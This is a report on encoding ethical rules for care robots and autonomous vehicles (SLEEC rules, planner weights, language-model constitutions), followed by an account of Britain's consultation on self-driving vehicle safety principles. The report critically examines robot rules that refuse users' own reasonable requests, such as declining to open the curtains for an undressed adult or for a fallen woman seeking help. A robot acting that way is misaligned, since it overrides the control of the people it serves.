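The curtain rule went through these last stages twice. Townsend and colleagues first had the robot refuse to open the curtains if the user is undressed. They judged that this protects privacy but reduces autonomy and could upset the user, so they added a second defeater that has the robot open them anyway if the user is highly distressed. This version improves autonomy and psychological health but reduces privacy.

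Like GenEth, the method draws on W. D. Ross's list of duties, but GenEth infers priorities from an ethicist's verdicts, while SLEEC rule-writers state them directly. Townsend and colleagues avoid a general ranking of the principles and want stakeholders to rank them for each situation. But they present the dressing robot as a proof of concept and identify no participants. The curtain rule therefore illustrates what the method produces but is not evidence of what people who need help dressing would choose.

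### The order of the exceptions

Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, show how to build such rules into robot software. Their version of the curtain rule works like this:

- If the user asks, open the curtains,
- unless the user is undressed, in which case refuse and explain why,
- unless the user is distressed, in which case warn the user and open them.

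Software needs an answer for every combination of these conditions. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, worked out a translation into logic that supplies one. If *A* means that the user asks, *U* that the user is undressed and *D* that the user is distressed, the rule becomes:

$$(A \wedge \neg U \rightarrow \text{open}) \wedge (A \wedge U \wedge \neg D \rightarrow \text{refuse, explain}) \wedge (A \wedge U \wedge D \rightarrow \text{warn, open})$$

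The exceptions are nested, so distress matters only if the user is undressed. Casadei and colleagues use the same logic in their formula, but they write in the text that the robot follows the last exception whose condition holds. If a user is dressed but distressed, a robot following the formula only opens the curtains, while one following the text also gives a warning, although the user has nothing to be warned about.

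The difference matters more if somebody lists the exceptions in the opposite order. The table shows what the robot does when the user asks for open curtains.

| User | Undressed listed first, nested | Undressed listed first, last exception wins | Distressed listed first, nested | Distressed listed first, last exception wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed, calm | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Dressed, distressed | Open | Warn, open | Warn, open | Warn, open |
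| Undressed, calm | Refuse | Refuse | **Open** | Refuse |
| Undressed, distressed | Warn, open | Warn, open | **Refuse** | **Refuse** |

The published order ranks relieving distress above privacy. If the order were reversed, the robot would refuse an undressed user however upset they were. Whoever writes the list therefore chooses how these values are ranked.

Under the nested reading, reversing the order also makes the robot open the curtains when the user is calm but undressed, because it checks for undress only after finding distress. A lawyer or carer who proposes an order therefore has to know how the software will apply it, and SLEEC researchers do not all use the same reading. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a SLEEC language in which the outermost exception that holds takes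 priority, which in a list like this one presumably means the last exception that holds.

The ranking itself is also open to objection, because the person asking for open curtains is the one whose privacy is at stake. Refusing protects the user's privacy if privacy means secrecy, but if it means control, an undressed adult who wants the curtains open has already exercised it, and the robot takes that control away by refusing. The robot could instead ask, "You're not dressed. Shall I open them anyway?" in case the user has forgotten.

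The distress exception also gives people a reason to get upset, since shouting gets the curtains opened when a calm request would be refused. Quiet people would do worse under this rule than people who show their feelings, which may not be what anyone intended by "empathetic".

### A patient refuses medicine

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) extend the method to a care robot whose user refuses medicine. They map the decision on a "decision ladder", a diagram from research on how people make decisions at work. On the way up the ladder, the robot receives an alert, gathers information and identifies the situation. At the top, people compare the options and decide which goal has priority. On the way down, the robot turns their decision into tasks and carries them out.

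Townsend and colleagues leave the highest-level decisions to people partly because they think machines cannot yet weigh options in context. This reason is weaker now, because the best current models often choose socially appropriate actions in simulated homes. A better reason is that someone has to be accountable for the priorities.

The ladder produces four rules in ordinary language. The researchers then encode these rules in the SLEEC language, but the encoded versions do not quite match the original wording.

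| Medicine | Situation | Rule in words | Rule in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | High urgency | Give it and call support immediately | Do both within 1 minute |
| Critical | Moderate urgency | Wait 2 hours, then give it and call support | Do both within **1 minute** |
| Critical | Low urgency | Wait 2 hours, then give it and call support | Do both **within** 2 hours |
| Not critical | Fewer than 10 refusals | Do not give it, and count the refusal | Count the refusal |
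| Not critical | 10 refusals | Call support and restart the count | Call support and restart the count |

As worded, the rule gives someone who refuses a moderately urgent medicine two hours to reconsider, but the code requires the robot to give the medicine within a minute. At low urgency, the code lets the robot either wait two hours or act at once. These are probably mistakes in an illustrative example, but they would be serious in a working robot, and a nurse who had approved the wording would have no reason to suspect them.

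A more basic problem is that the rules, as worded, depend on whether the medicine is critical and urgent, but not on whether the patient has the mental capacity to decide. In English law, an adult with that capacity may refuse even life-saving treatment. When a refusal is dangerous, GenEth's robot calls a nurse, while a robot following these rules also gives the medicine.

Someone who takes medicine every day, or a nurse who gives it, might well have noticed this. But Townsend and colleagues leave stakeholder interviews to future work, so they set the priorities in the example themselves. They focus on interviewing doctors, nurses and carers, although they mention elsewhere that patients could help set the priorities. They also suggest that the people making these choices imagine not knowing their own place in society, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. A doctor would then have to consider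 the rule as if they might be the patient.

### Checking the rules for conflicts

Rules from different people can clash in ways that are hard to spot by reading. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that translates a set of SLEEC rules into logic and searches for situations where the robot cannot obey them all. It also looks for redundant rules, rules that block something the robot is supposed to do, and gaps that could still allow a known harm.

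Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate such checks on ALMI, a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Two of its rules concern emergencies:

- When a smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, call within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

The check finds a conflict when a person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm then goes off. One rule requires the robot to make a call that the other forbids. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute, so that the robot still has time to report the fire.

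This removes the contradiction, but it also lets the robot call after a minute against the wishes of anyone who falls, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have removed the contradiction and kept the four-minute ban. A program can identify the conflict, but a person still has to choose between these repairs. The ACCOMPANY participants, who wanted the alarm to go off eventually even if Louis objected, might have preferred a third version.

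A second check reveals a worse problem with the original rule. The robot would never call for help for someone lying unresponsive on the floor, because an unconscious person cannot agree to the call. The revised rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not agree. To follow it, the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and listening for a reply. Writing the rules can therefore change what developers have to build. If developers can't build what is needed, or if stakeholders can't agree, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the project, which they consider a good outcome.

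Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define ALMI's tasks, which were to help with cooking and respond to emergencies. Calinescu and colleagues do not report whether the same people helped write the emergency rules.

The largest test of the checking program covered 233 rules for nine systems, from care robots to drones that look for tree disease. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report in *LEGOS-SLEEC* that eight people wrote the rules: two engineers, a doctor, a lawyer, a psychologist, a philosopher, an ethicist and a safety analyst. None took part as a user. Feng and colleagues count 62 problems in the rules, while Kolyakov and colleagues count 40 for what appears to be the same exercise. By either count, well-qualified people seem to often write rules with logical faults.

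SLEEC researchers say their language is accessible to people without technical training because it resembles English. But Kolyakov and colleagues report that the rule-writers found it difficult and slow to write in, and often had to guess which typing error or undefined term had caused a problem. A new version flags these errors and gives shorter explanations of conflicts. All four people who tried both versions worked faster with the new one, but that is a very small sample, and none of them was a user either.

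A check for contradictions also cannot show that a formal rule means what its author intended. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, use the program on body sensors that monitor a patient's health. It finds a real conflict between two rules. If a patient withdraws consent to part of the monitoring while outdoors, one rule requires the tracking to stop and the other requires it to continue. But their formula for consent has a different fault. The rule as stated in words allows the system to monitor only the vital signs the patient has authorised, while the formula applies this limit only to patients who have consented to full monitoring. Taken alone, the formula does not protect patients who have consented to only part of the monitoring, who need the limit most.

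Silva Junior and colleagues want stakeholders to negotiate when values conflict, but they treat safety as non-negotiable and autonomy and privacy as open to compromise. Many people would accept that for a heart monitor, but it decides much of the outcome before negotiation begins.

### Enforcing the rules on a working robot

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, software that applies the rules while a robot is operating. It runs alongside the robot's main program, so developers can change a rule without rewriting the rest of the software. When a rule's conditions hold, SLEEC@run.time sends the robot a task that overrides what the robot had planned.

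The researchers' example is a humanoid robot that guides people with diabetes through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. It follows nine rules on matters such as closing the door, sharing medical data and waking a patient for lunch. They generated 750 test cases by setting the conditions at random, and the software chose the expected response in all of them. Each choice took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, too short a delay for a patient to notice. The delay grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses but should stay small for rule sets of a realistic size.

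In these tests, a program simulated the patients and the robot's sensor input. The researchers also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, although that prototype does not yet handle time limits.

The perfect score means that the software followed the rules, which is different from treating patients well. The exercise rule shows why. If a patient isn't exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

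- If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them.
- If the robot has already encouraged them, ask what they want to do.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

The software treats these exceptions as nested, so the robot checks for physical problems only if the patient has done too few repetitions and it has already tried encouragement. A patient who finishes every repetition and then feels pain therefore gets the next exercise, and one who stops early because of pain is encouraged first. Both responses would be scored as correct in the test.

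De Sanctis and colleagues defend the order as a way to distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem without unnecessary interruptions. They add that the robot's main program should deal with severe problems. That is reasonable if somebody makes sure it does, but a physiotherapist might have put pain first.

The researchers interviewed four academics about the rules, choosing experts who were easy to reach (convenience sampling). All four worked in areas related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods. The interviewers asked whether each rule was correct and linked to the right principles, and whether any rules were missing. No physiotherapist reviewed the rules, and no patients, nurses or carers took part.

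The experts improved the rules. For example, when the room is too warm, the robot now asks a patient who wants privacy whether it may leave the door open. The experts also disagreed about why the robot should withhold medical data if the patient hasn't consented. Two thought that this protected the patient's autonomy, and one considered it a legal requirement. The researchers adopted the legal view, which changed the rule's labels but not the robot's behaviour. The published labels therefore reflect a judgement that most of those who discussed it did not share.

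Some choices were never presented to the experts as ethical questions. For example, the code defines "too warm" as 26 degrees Celsius or more. The robot uses this threshold to decide when to question a patient's wish for a closed door, but an older patient with poor circulation might well want a different threshold.

### Values as weights in a car's planner

Rules with exceptions suit a robot that faces distinct choices, such as whether to open the curtains. A car adjusts its speed and position many times a second, so its planner usually gives each possible path a numerical penalty and picks the path with the lowest. Values are represented by the weights used to calculate that penalty.

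In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Sarah Thornton, Chris Gerdes and colleagues (2018) connected values such as safety, legality and mobility to the speed control of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing that it can't fully see. The planner estimates the probability that a hidden pedestrian is there and picks the speed with the best expected score. The engineers themselves designed the trade-off between mobility and safety. The car approaches faster if mobility has a high weight and slows down if safety does, even though there may be no pedestrian.

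Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, started from 20 recommendations by an expert group that advised the European Commission. They calculate each road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. In outline, the ethical part of a path's cost is

$$J = w_B J_B + w_M J_M + w_E J_E + w_R J_R$$

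Here *J*_B measures the total risk, *J*_M measures the position of the worst-off person, *J*_E measures how unequally the path distributes risk, and *J*_R adjusts for who is responsible for creating the risk. Each *w* is a weight. A fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk, which is a limit rather than a weighted term.

The weights can change which path a car chooses. In an invented example that counts only total risk and inequality, path 1 exposes a cyclist to 3 units of risk and the car's passenger to 1. Path 2 leaves the cyclist more room and exposes the cyclist to 2 units and the passenger to 2.5. If total risk has a weight of 1 and inequality, the difference between the two people's risks, has a weight of *w*, path 1 scores 4 + 2*w* and path 2 scores 4.5 + 0.5*w*. The car chooses the path with the lower score, so it gives the cyclist more room only if *w* is greater than one third.

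The European experts recommended principles but no value for *w*. Geisslinger and colleagues chose the weights for their own tests on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Members of the public could supply weights instead, as they supplied penalties for errors in Chan and colleagues' survey. But few people could say whether inequality deserves a weight of 0.2 or 0.5. It would make more sense to show them how the car passes a cyclist under each weight and ask which they would accept.

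### Constitutions drafted by language models

Google DeepMind has tried something similar with robots controlled by language models. Its robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that the model uses when deciding what to do. The model interprets the words, so nobody has to define "undressed" or set a temperature.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had models write the rules as well. The models drafted them from images of real scenes and hospital injury reports, then revised the drafts to add nuance. The researchers compared decisions made under these rules with human judgements of which actions were desirable. The best generated constitution reached 84.3% agreement, higher than with human-written constitutions or no constitution.

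A follow-up, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), derived rules from decisions that robots and AI systems make in 824 works of science fiction. Constitutions raised agreement with people's votes from 79.4% to 95.8%.

This reverses the usual order, as in the SLEEC method, where people are supposed to discuss the rules before anyone builds them in. Here, models draft the rules and people judge the resulting decisions, which is easier than discussing rules for someone with no training in law or logic. It also tests the consequences of a rule directly, which the SLEEC studies did little of with people outside the research field.

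Measuring agreement with a majority hides who disagreed, and a short description of a scene cannot show how it feels to live with the robot. A constitution also leaves more to the model. When two of its rules conflict, the model determines which one prevails, and the result may change with the wording of the situation. The order of SLEEC exceptions can also be wrong, but anyone can inspect it. In the RobotValues study, models mostly did not follow instructions to put a particular value first, which is a reason for caution, although most of those models were small.

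### What gets lost between views and rules

The reason for a rule is often the first thing lost when the rule is written for a machine. Townsend and colleagues point out that opening the curtains at night with the lights off would not expose an undressed user. The robot will still refuse to open them unless somebody writes another exception. They also propose that the robot close the curtains before dressing someone, except on the third floor or above. That exception fails if somebody puts up a taller building across the street. A human carer who knows that the point is to keep strangers from looking in doesn't need either exception.

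Although the robot acts only on a rule's conditions, recording the reason for the rule helps people revise it. Silva Junior and colleagues record the source, principle and intended benefit behind each ethical goal so that a later developer can see why a rule exists.

Tone is even harder to preserve. Under the 2022 curtain rule, the robot tells an undressed person that the curtains cannot be opened "while you, the user, are undressed". A carer would say something kinder, or hand over a dressing gown first. The rehabilitation robot has rules to "encourage" patients and wake them "gently", but whoever programs the voice must decide how to do this. Participants in the Swiss nursing home study cared a great deal about tone and wanted a calm robot. A language model could choose better words, if someone checks how residents react to them.

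Rules also turn negotiation into a fixed set of outcomes. The paid carer who wanted Marie to be able to move her exercise times had in mind a conversation in which either side might give way. When a patient wants food outside the diet, the rehabilitation robot explains why the diet matters, then serves the prescribed meal. It offers an approved alternative only if the exercise results allow it or the patient is particularly distressed. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that a later version could let patients negotiate what the robot does. Until then, if a patient has a good reason that the rules don't cover, the robot can't take it into account.

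Finally, no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, a point Calinescu and colleagues make by quoting Alan Turing. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a rule set is sufficient. The automated check for gaps doesn't solve this, because it looks only for harms that somebody has already described. Suppose a woman slips while dressing, can't reach her phone, and calmly asks the robot to open the curtains so that a neighbour will see her. She is undressed and not distressed, so the robot refuses and explains why. A default that sends unusual requests to a human carer might help her, but only if the robot recognised her request as unusual.

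## How did consultation shape Britain's safety standard for self-driving vehicles?

Britain is writing safety principles for self-driving vehicles, and they will have legal force. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 obliges the transport secretary to set these principles out in a statement, and to have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely on public roads. Under the Act, the principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with the vehicles than without them.

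The Act does not define a careful and competent driver. To work out what the statement should say, the Department for Transport held a call for evidence, commissioned workshops with members of the public, and then consulted on a draft.

### What Parliament had already decided

The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) recounts how the standard came about. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, considered three options: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much. The previous government then proposed the careful and competent standard, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

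By 2025, respondents could therefore argue about what "careful and competent" meant and whether the standard should be higher, but the Act ruled out a lower one. Some groups felt they had missed the earlier stages. Cycling UK (2019) told the Law Commission that industry, academics and most of government had "consistently neglected to engage" with organisations like it.

### Three ways of asking

| | Call for evidence | Public workshops | Consultation on the draft |
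|---|---|---|---|
| When | 10 June to 1 September 2025 | Between December 2025 and March 2026 | 17 June to 9 September 2026 |
| Who took part | 65 organisations and 15 individuals | 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers | Open to anyone; no figures published yet |
| What they were asked | 39 questions about how to use the principles, set the standard and measure safety | What "careful and competent" means and how a vehicle could show that it qualifies | 36 questions, including whether they agree with each principle |
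| Analysis | Officials counted the closed answers and grouped written ones by theme | Researchers looked for themes and compared surveys from before and after | The department may use AI to analyse responses |

A companion paper with the same main title, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises the call for evidence and shows which kinds of organisation responded.

| Type of organisation | Responses |
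|---|---|
| Safety and road user groups | 11 |
| Research, consultancy and professional organisations | 10 |
| Insurance | 9 |
| Vehicle developers and manufacturers | 7 |
| Trade bodies | 7 |
| Legal | 5 |
| Local government | 4 |
| Vehicle operators | 4 |
| Emergency services, highway authorities, other public bodies and others | 8 |
| Disability groups, academia, local representative groups, vehicle supply chain | 0 |

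Insurers, developers, trade bodies and operators sent 27 of the 65 responses. Nine respondents were insurers and none was listed as a disability group, although the department was asking whether the vehicles would be safe for disabled people. The breakdown may miss some groups because the form asked organisations to describe themselves. A disability charity could have chosen a different category, and an academic could have responded as an individual. The breakdown also doesn't show how many of the 15 individuals were disabled or how many drove.

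The list is unsurprising, since responding was voluntary. Answering 39 questions, many of them technical, is easier for an organisation with policy staff than for a wheelchair user who worries about being hit at a crossing and has no specialist help. Pitts reports in *Response to the Statement of Safety Principles for AVs* that the transport technology trade body ITS UK prepared its answers in a specialist members' forum.

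Percentages from such a group are weak evidence of public opinion. On one question, 85% agreement meant about 50 of the 59 people and organisations who answered, and a charity with thousands of members counted the same as one individual. A call for evidence is more useful for collecting arguments and facts, but that makes missing groups a bigger problem, because officials may never hear what only those groups know.

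The summary also attributes most views to "many" or "several" respondents without separating insurers from road safety groups, which makes it hard to tell who held which view. The question about the implications of an equivalent standard had no tick-box answer, so nobody outside the department can tell whether most respondents wanted a higher standard.

In their written answers, respondents disagreed about how high the standard should be. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), a safety charity, argued in its *Automated vehicles* (2025) that careful and competent driving should be "a floor, not a ceiling". It accepted that a higher standard might delay the vehicles, but thought early accidents could halt their introduction and damage public confidence. Other respondents thought careful and competent driving was a realistic standard and warned that a higher one would raise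 costs and discourage investment.

### What 84 members of the public thought

The workshops reached people who would probably never have answered the call for evidence. DG Cities and Reed Mobility ran them in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Because the research was deliberative, participants watched a video, questioned an expert and looked at casualty figures before sorting driving scenarios and types of safety evidence. The Department for Transport's report, *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), presents a range of views but does not estimate how common each is nationally.

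Rural non-drivers were the hardest to recruit, partly because the journey to Norwich put people off. Only 11 came, though rural people without cars may have the most to gain from driverless transport. None of the workshops took place in Wales, where the statement will also apply, or in London, where a driverless taxi service may launch first.

Before the workshops, 38% of the 87 people surveyed thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for self-driving vehicles. Afterwards, 73% of 84 people did. The share who were unsure fell from 45% to 17%, which accounts for most of the change.

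This increase depends heavily on how the researchers explained "careful and competent". They showed participants a graph of driving quality with careful and competent driving at the top, well above the average driver. Many had not understood the phrase that way, and one non-driver in Stirling thought half of all drivers were careful and competent. Participants accepted the benchmark once it was clear that it meant better than average, and the researchers recommended defining it as the standard of only the very best drivers.

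The draft statement contains no such definition. Its closest equivalent is a requirement that comparisons use data representative of British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. Many drivers who meet those conditions are still mediocre, so the 73% approved of a stricter standard than the one a developer might have to meet.

Participants also wanted the government to set the standard and an independent party to check that companies met it. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification and 16 chose real-world safety outcomes. Only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver, the comparison the Act is based on.

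### The draft principles

The department published the workshop findings and the draft statement on the same day, 17 June 2026. Under the draft, self-driving vehicles should:

1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users.
2. Stay under control at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards.
4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably.
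6. Improve road safety for all.
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision.
8. Interact safely with emergency services.
9. Drive themselves only within the limits of their design.
10. Suit the territory where they operate, including in any comparison with human drivers.

The Department for Transport says it developed the third principle, on hazards, from a theme raised in both the call and the workshops. Respondents to the call named hazard perception as a mark of careful and competent driving, and workshop participants named anticipating hazards. But the principle would probably have appeared without either exercise, because any driving examiner would have suggested the same thing.

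**Traffic rules.** The first principle has the same documented sources, but the workshop participants disagreed about how strict it should be. Rural non-drivers wanted the vehicles to follow the Highway Code very closely. Rural drivers thought a vehicle should cross road markings when safety required it, and some feared that rigid obedience would frustrate other drivers into doing something dangerous. RoSPA similarly warned that a vehicle that stops abruptly at an amber light could be hit from behind. The draft contains no exception to the first principle, which is consistent with the views of the non-drivers and of most of the public in the earlier Driverless Futures surveys. The department doesn't say how it weighed the drivers' objection.

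The sixth and seventh principles grew out of a principle on equality and fairness that the department proposed in its call for evidence. The proposal had the support of 85% of respondents. Many respondents wanted to add that the vehicles should make every group of road users safer, rather than improve average safety while putting some groups in greater danger. Principle 6 promises better safety "for all", but its explanatory text rules out only a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group. If cyclists faced slightly more danger while everyone else became safer, a developer could argue that the increase was not disproportionate.

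Respondents also worried that the vehicles would fail to recognise some people, such as wheelchair users and people who are not white. Under Principle 7, vehicles should be considerate around disabled people, children, older adults, cyclists and motorcyclists. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention race, and it leaves out horse riders, whom respondents and rural drivers had both raised. The motorcycle industry did get its riders named, but being "considerate" is not a technical requirement. MCIA's *Autonomous Vehicles* had asked for clear, enforceable technical requirements because the vehicles still detect motorcycles inconsistently.

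The eighth principle, on emergency services, is harder to trace to the consultation. The Department for Transport lists two responses from emergency services and police, but its summary includes no theme about how vehicles should respond to them. Rural drivers in the workshops said that self-driving vehicles should pull over for emergency vehicles, which matches the principle, but nothing published shows that their comments led to it.

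Many respondents wanted officials to check that a vehicle could handle the roads and conditions its maker designed it for, and workshop participants readily accepted this idea. Principle 9 reflects it, but the idea was already common in the industry and in international rules, so the responses may only have confirmed it.

### What the department declined to do

The Act allows either an equivalent standard or a higher one. The department chose the equivalent standard and called it a minimum. This went against the views of RoSPA and some workshop participants, though perhaps not those of most respondents. The department also cited a DG Cities survey that found a higher standard could significantly increase public support for the vehicles.

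One of the department's reasons for not setting a standard higher than "careful and competent" was that nobody had defined one, a point that industry respondents had stressed. This argument is weak, because the department also concedes that no clear definition of "careful and competent" emerged from the call. Its argument about delay is stronger. A proposed United Nations regulation would require vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. If Britain asked for more, developers might have to meet extra requirements, which would delay any lifesaving benefit from the vehicles. Unlike RoSPA, the department was unwilling to accept that delay.

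The department cited research by Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, to show that existing self-driving vehicles can improve safety. Waymo reported that, over 56.7 million miles, its vehicles had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers. The department acknowledged that the figures come from one company operating outside Britain. They also mainly show an improvement on average drivers, which is a lower standard than the Act sets.

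The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, which one respondent to the call and one workshop participant had suggested. It replied that small British trials would not produce enough data and that collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons to leave a target out of the authorisation test, but they are weaker for the annual report on the whole fleet, which the Act also requires, because data will build up each year. The workshop researchers had recommended defining robust outcome measures as part of developing the statement, but the draft adds none to the two general aims in the Act.

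Before the call began, the department had proposed leaving out three possible principles: driving without human monitoring, cyber resilience (withstanding hacking) and explainability (being able to show why a vehicle acted as it did). Of the 61 who answered, 61% agreed with its approach and 26% disagreed. Most objectors wanted to include cyber resilience, explainability or both. Some pointed out that approving a vehicle is a one-off check, while protection against hacking has to keep changing. Others said people would not trust a vehicle whose behaviour nobody could explain.

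The department left all three out of the statement. It considers the first implicit in the rest of the statement and the other two better dealt with elsewhere. For cyber security, it points to a separate document on the wider regulations, but it doesn't say where explainability should be covered. On explainability, the department sided with most respondents to the call, but the Driverless Futures surveys suggest that the wider public cares more about explanations. Some workshop participants also wanted a vehicle to tell passengers what it was doing.

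It also left out several suggestions about matters other than the driving itself, including passenger wellbeing, software updates and sharing lessons from accidents. It says licences and other regulations will cover these.

### Responses to the draft

The law required the Department for Transport to seek the views of organisations representing road users, road safety groups and self-driving vehicle businesses. Anyone else could respond too, and according to the consultation paper they needed no technical expertise. However, the paper gave the closing date as the placeholder "xx mmm 2026", so readers had to find the real date elsewhere, for example in the department's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

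ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft as a foundation but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Workshop participants had also found "careful and competent" too vague and wanted something measurable. Since members of the public who distrust industry asked for the same thing as an industry body, the request is unlikely to be a way to make developers' work easier.

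A month after the consultation closed, a committee of London's elected assembly examined who may refuse a driverless taxi service, which the draft doesn't address. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the national government decides whether companies may test vehicles in the city, and Transport for London (TfL) has no say. The government also issues permits for passenger services, but it needs TfL's consent for a service in London. The committee wants TfL, which already licenses taxis, to issue these permits instead.

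The committee doubts that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's streets, and a former head of transport in San Francisco questioned the companies' safety claims in evidence to the committee. The committee also reports that the vehicles on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible and that private hire drivers fear for their livelihoods. A vehicle could satisfy all ten principles without being wheelchair accessible. The published breakdown of the call for evidence lists neither disability groups nor private hire drivers as a group, so the London inquiry raised concerns that the national process could easily have missed.

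### How much did the answers change?

The best-documented influence of consultation is on the form of the statement. The call invited respondents to describe good driving in terms of capabilities, behaviours or outcomes. Most described behaviours, such as leaving space and anticipating hazards, and so did the workshop participants. The Department for Transport cites both the responses and the workshops in explaining why the principles describe behaviours, but it also cites British driving examiners and the Dutch vehicle authority, who already worked this way. The workshop researchers also recommended clear examples of what a vehicle should do in common and difficult situations, but the draft has only a sentence or two under each principle.

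The department kept its original position on the most contested points. The previous government had already favoured the equivalent standard, and the department had proposed both the fairness principle and the three omissions before it received any responses. Industry's arguments feature prominently in its reasons for not setting a higher standard, but the government already held that position. The responses gave officials supporting arguments and may have made them more confident, but neither effect is evidence that the responses changed anyone's mind.

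The influence of consultation is hard to trace more precisely because the department published no draft before the call. Several respondents said they couldn't judge what was missing from a statement they hadn't seen. The 2026 consultation allows a better test because anyone will be able to compare the draft with the final version. In June, the minister Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final statement would come before it for approval in 2027. As of early December 2026, the department appears to have published neither a response to the consultation nor a final text. If the final text defines "careful and competent" as the standard of the very best drivers, the workshops will have clearly affected the law.

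## Who should decide when experts and the public disagree?

In Britain, the Department for Transport chose what went into the draft safety principles, and Parliament will vote on the final text. They have the power to decide, but that doesn't show that they should have it. Better survey questions would resolve some disagreements between experts and the public, but people would still disagree about whether a car may favour a child over an old man, or how long a robot should leave Louis on the floor. The decision could rest with ethicists, the public, a panel that screens the public's preferences, an elected government, or the person using the machine.

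### Ethicists

The best argument for letting ethicists decide is that most people in many societies once accepted the subordination of women and the persecution of heretics. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) note that societies arguably overcame such views by using reason and ethical theory to challenge common intuitions. They also quote the philosopher John Harris, who dismisses the Moral Machine's survey of crash dilemmas as "useless" and finds it outrageous that individual preferences might decide who is spared.

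Ethicists disagree. If a trolley is about to kill five people, a utilitarian would divert it to kill one, some deontologists would not, and a strict egalitarian would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. A government that wants a particular answer can probably find an ethicist who will give it. Ethicists' judgments also change with the order and wording of the questions, much as other people's do, and a few ethicists hold views that hardly anyone would want in a machine. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) mentions David Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children and whose view implies that humanity should die out. Savulescu and colleagues worry about replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

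Ethicists can reply that they don't need to agree about everything. Anderson and Anderson would let machines act only where ethicists do agree, and they agree in some areas, since no major theory supports saving women before men. Such agreement is a good reason to give ethicists a strong advisory role, and perhaps a veto over some rules. It is a weaker reason to let them decide everything else, because knowing more about a question doesn't give someone the right to settle it for other people. Louis's physiotherapist, for example, may be correct that he would be safer in a care home, but she has no right to move him there.

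### Votes and survey data

The Moral Machine researchers would leave the decision to regulators. They argue that regulators should know what citizens want, might use those preferences to break a tie when experts disagree, and should be ready to explain decisions that go against them. This position is hard to object to, but it gives the public no real authority.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, go further. Ethicists have argued about principles for centuries without agreeing, so they propose combining ordinary people's judgments instead. A car would use the result only if it had no technical way to avoid the crash and the law did not say what to do. The system works in four steps:

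1. People compare pairs of crash outcomes. The researchers used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine.
2. For each person *i*, a program estimates a list of weights, β*ᵢ*, for 23 features of an outcome, such as how many people of each type it involves and whether they were crossing legally. An outcome with features *x* then scores β*ᵢ* · *x*.
3. The program averages everyone's weights: $\bar{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \beta_i$.
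4. In a crash, the car picks the outcome with the highest score under the average weights.

The average weights represent the individual models well. In 3,000 test dilemmas, they picked the same outcome as a vote among the models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. It is less certain that the models represent the people, because each visitor made only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters, 30 comparisons per voter identified the right winner only 84% of the time.

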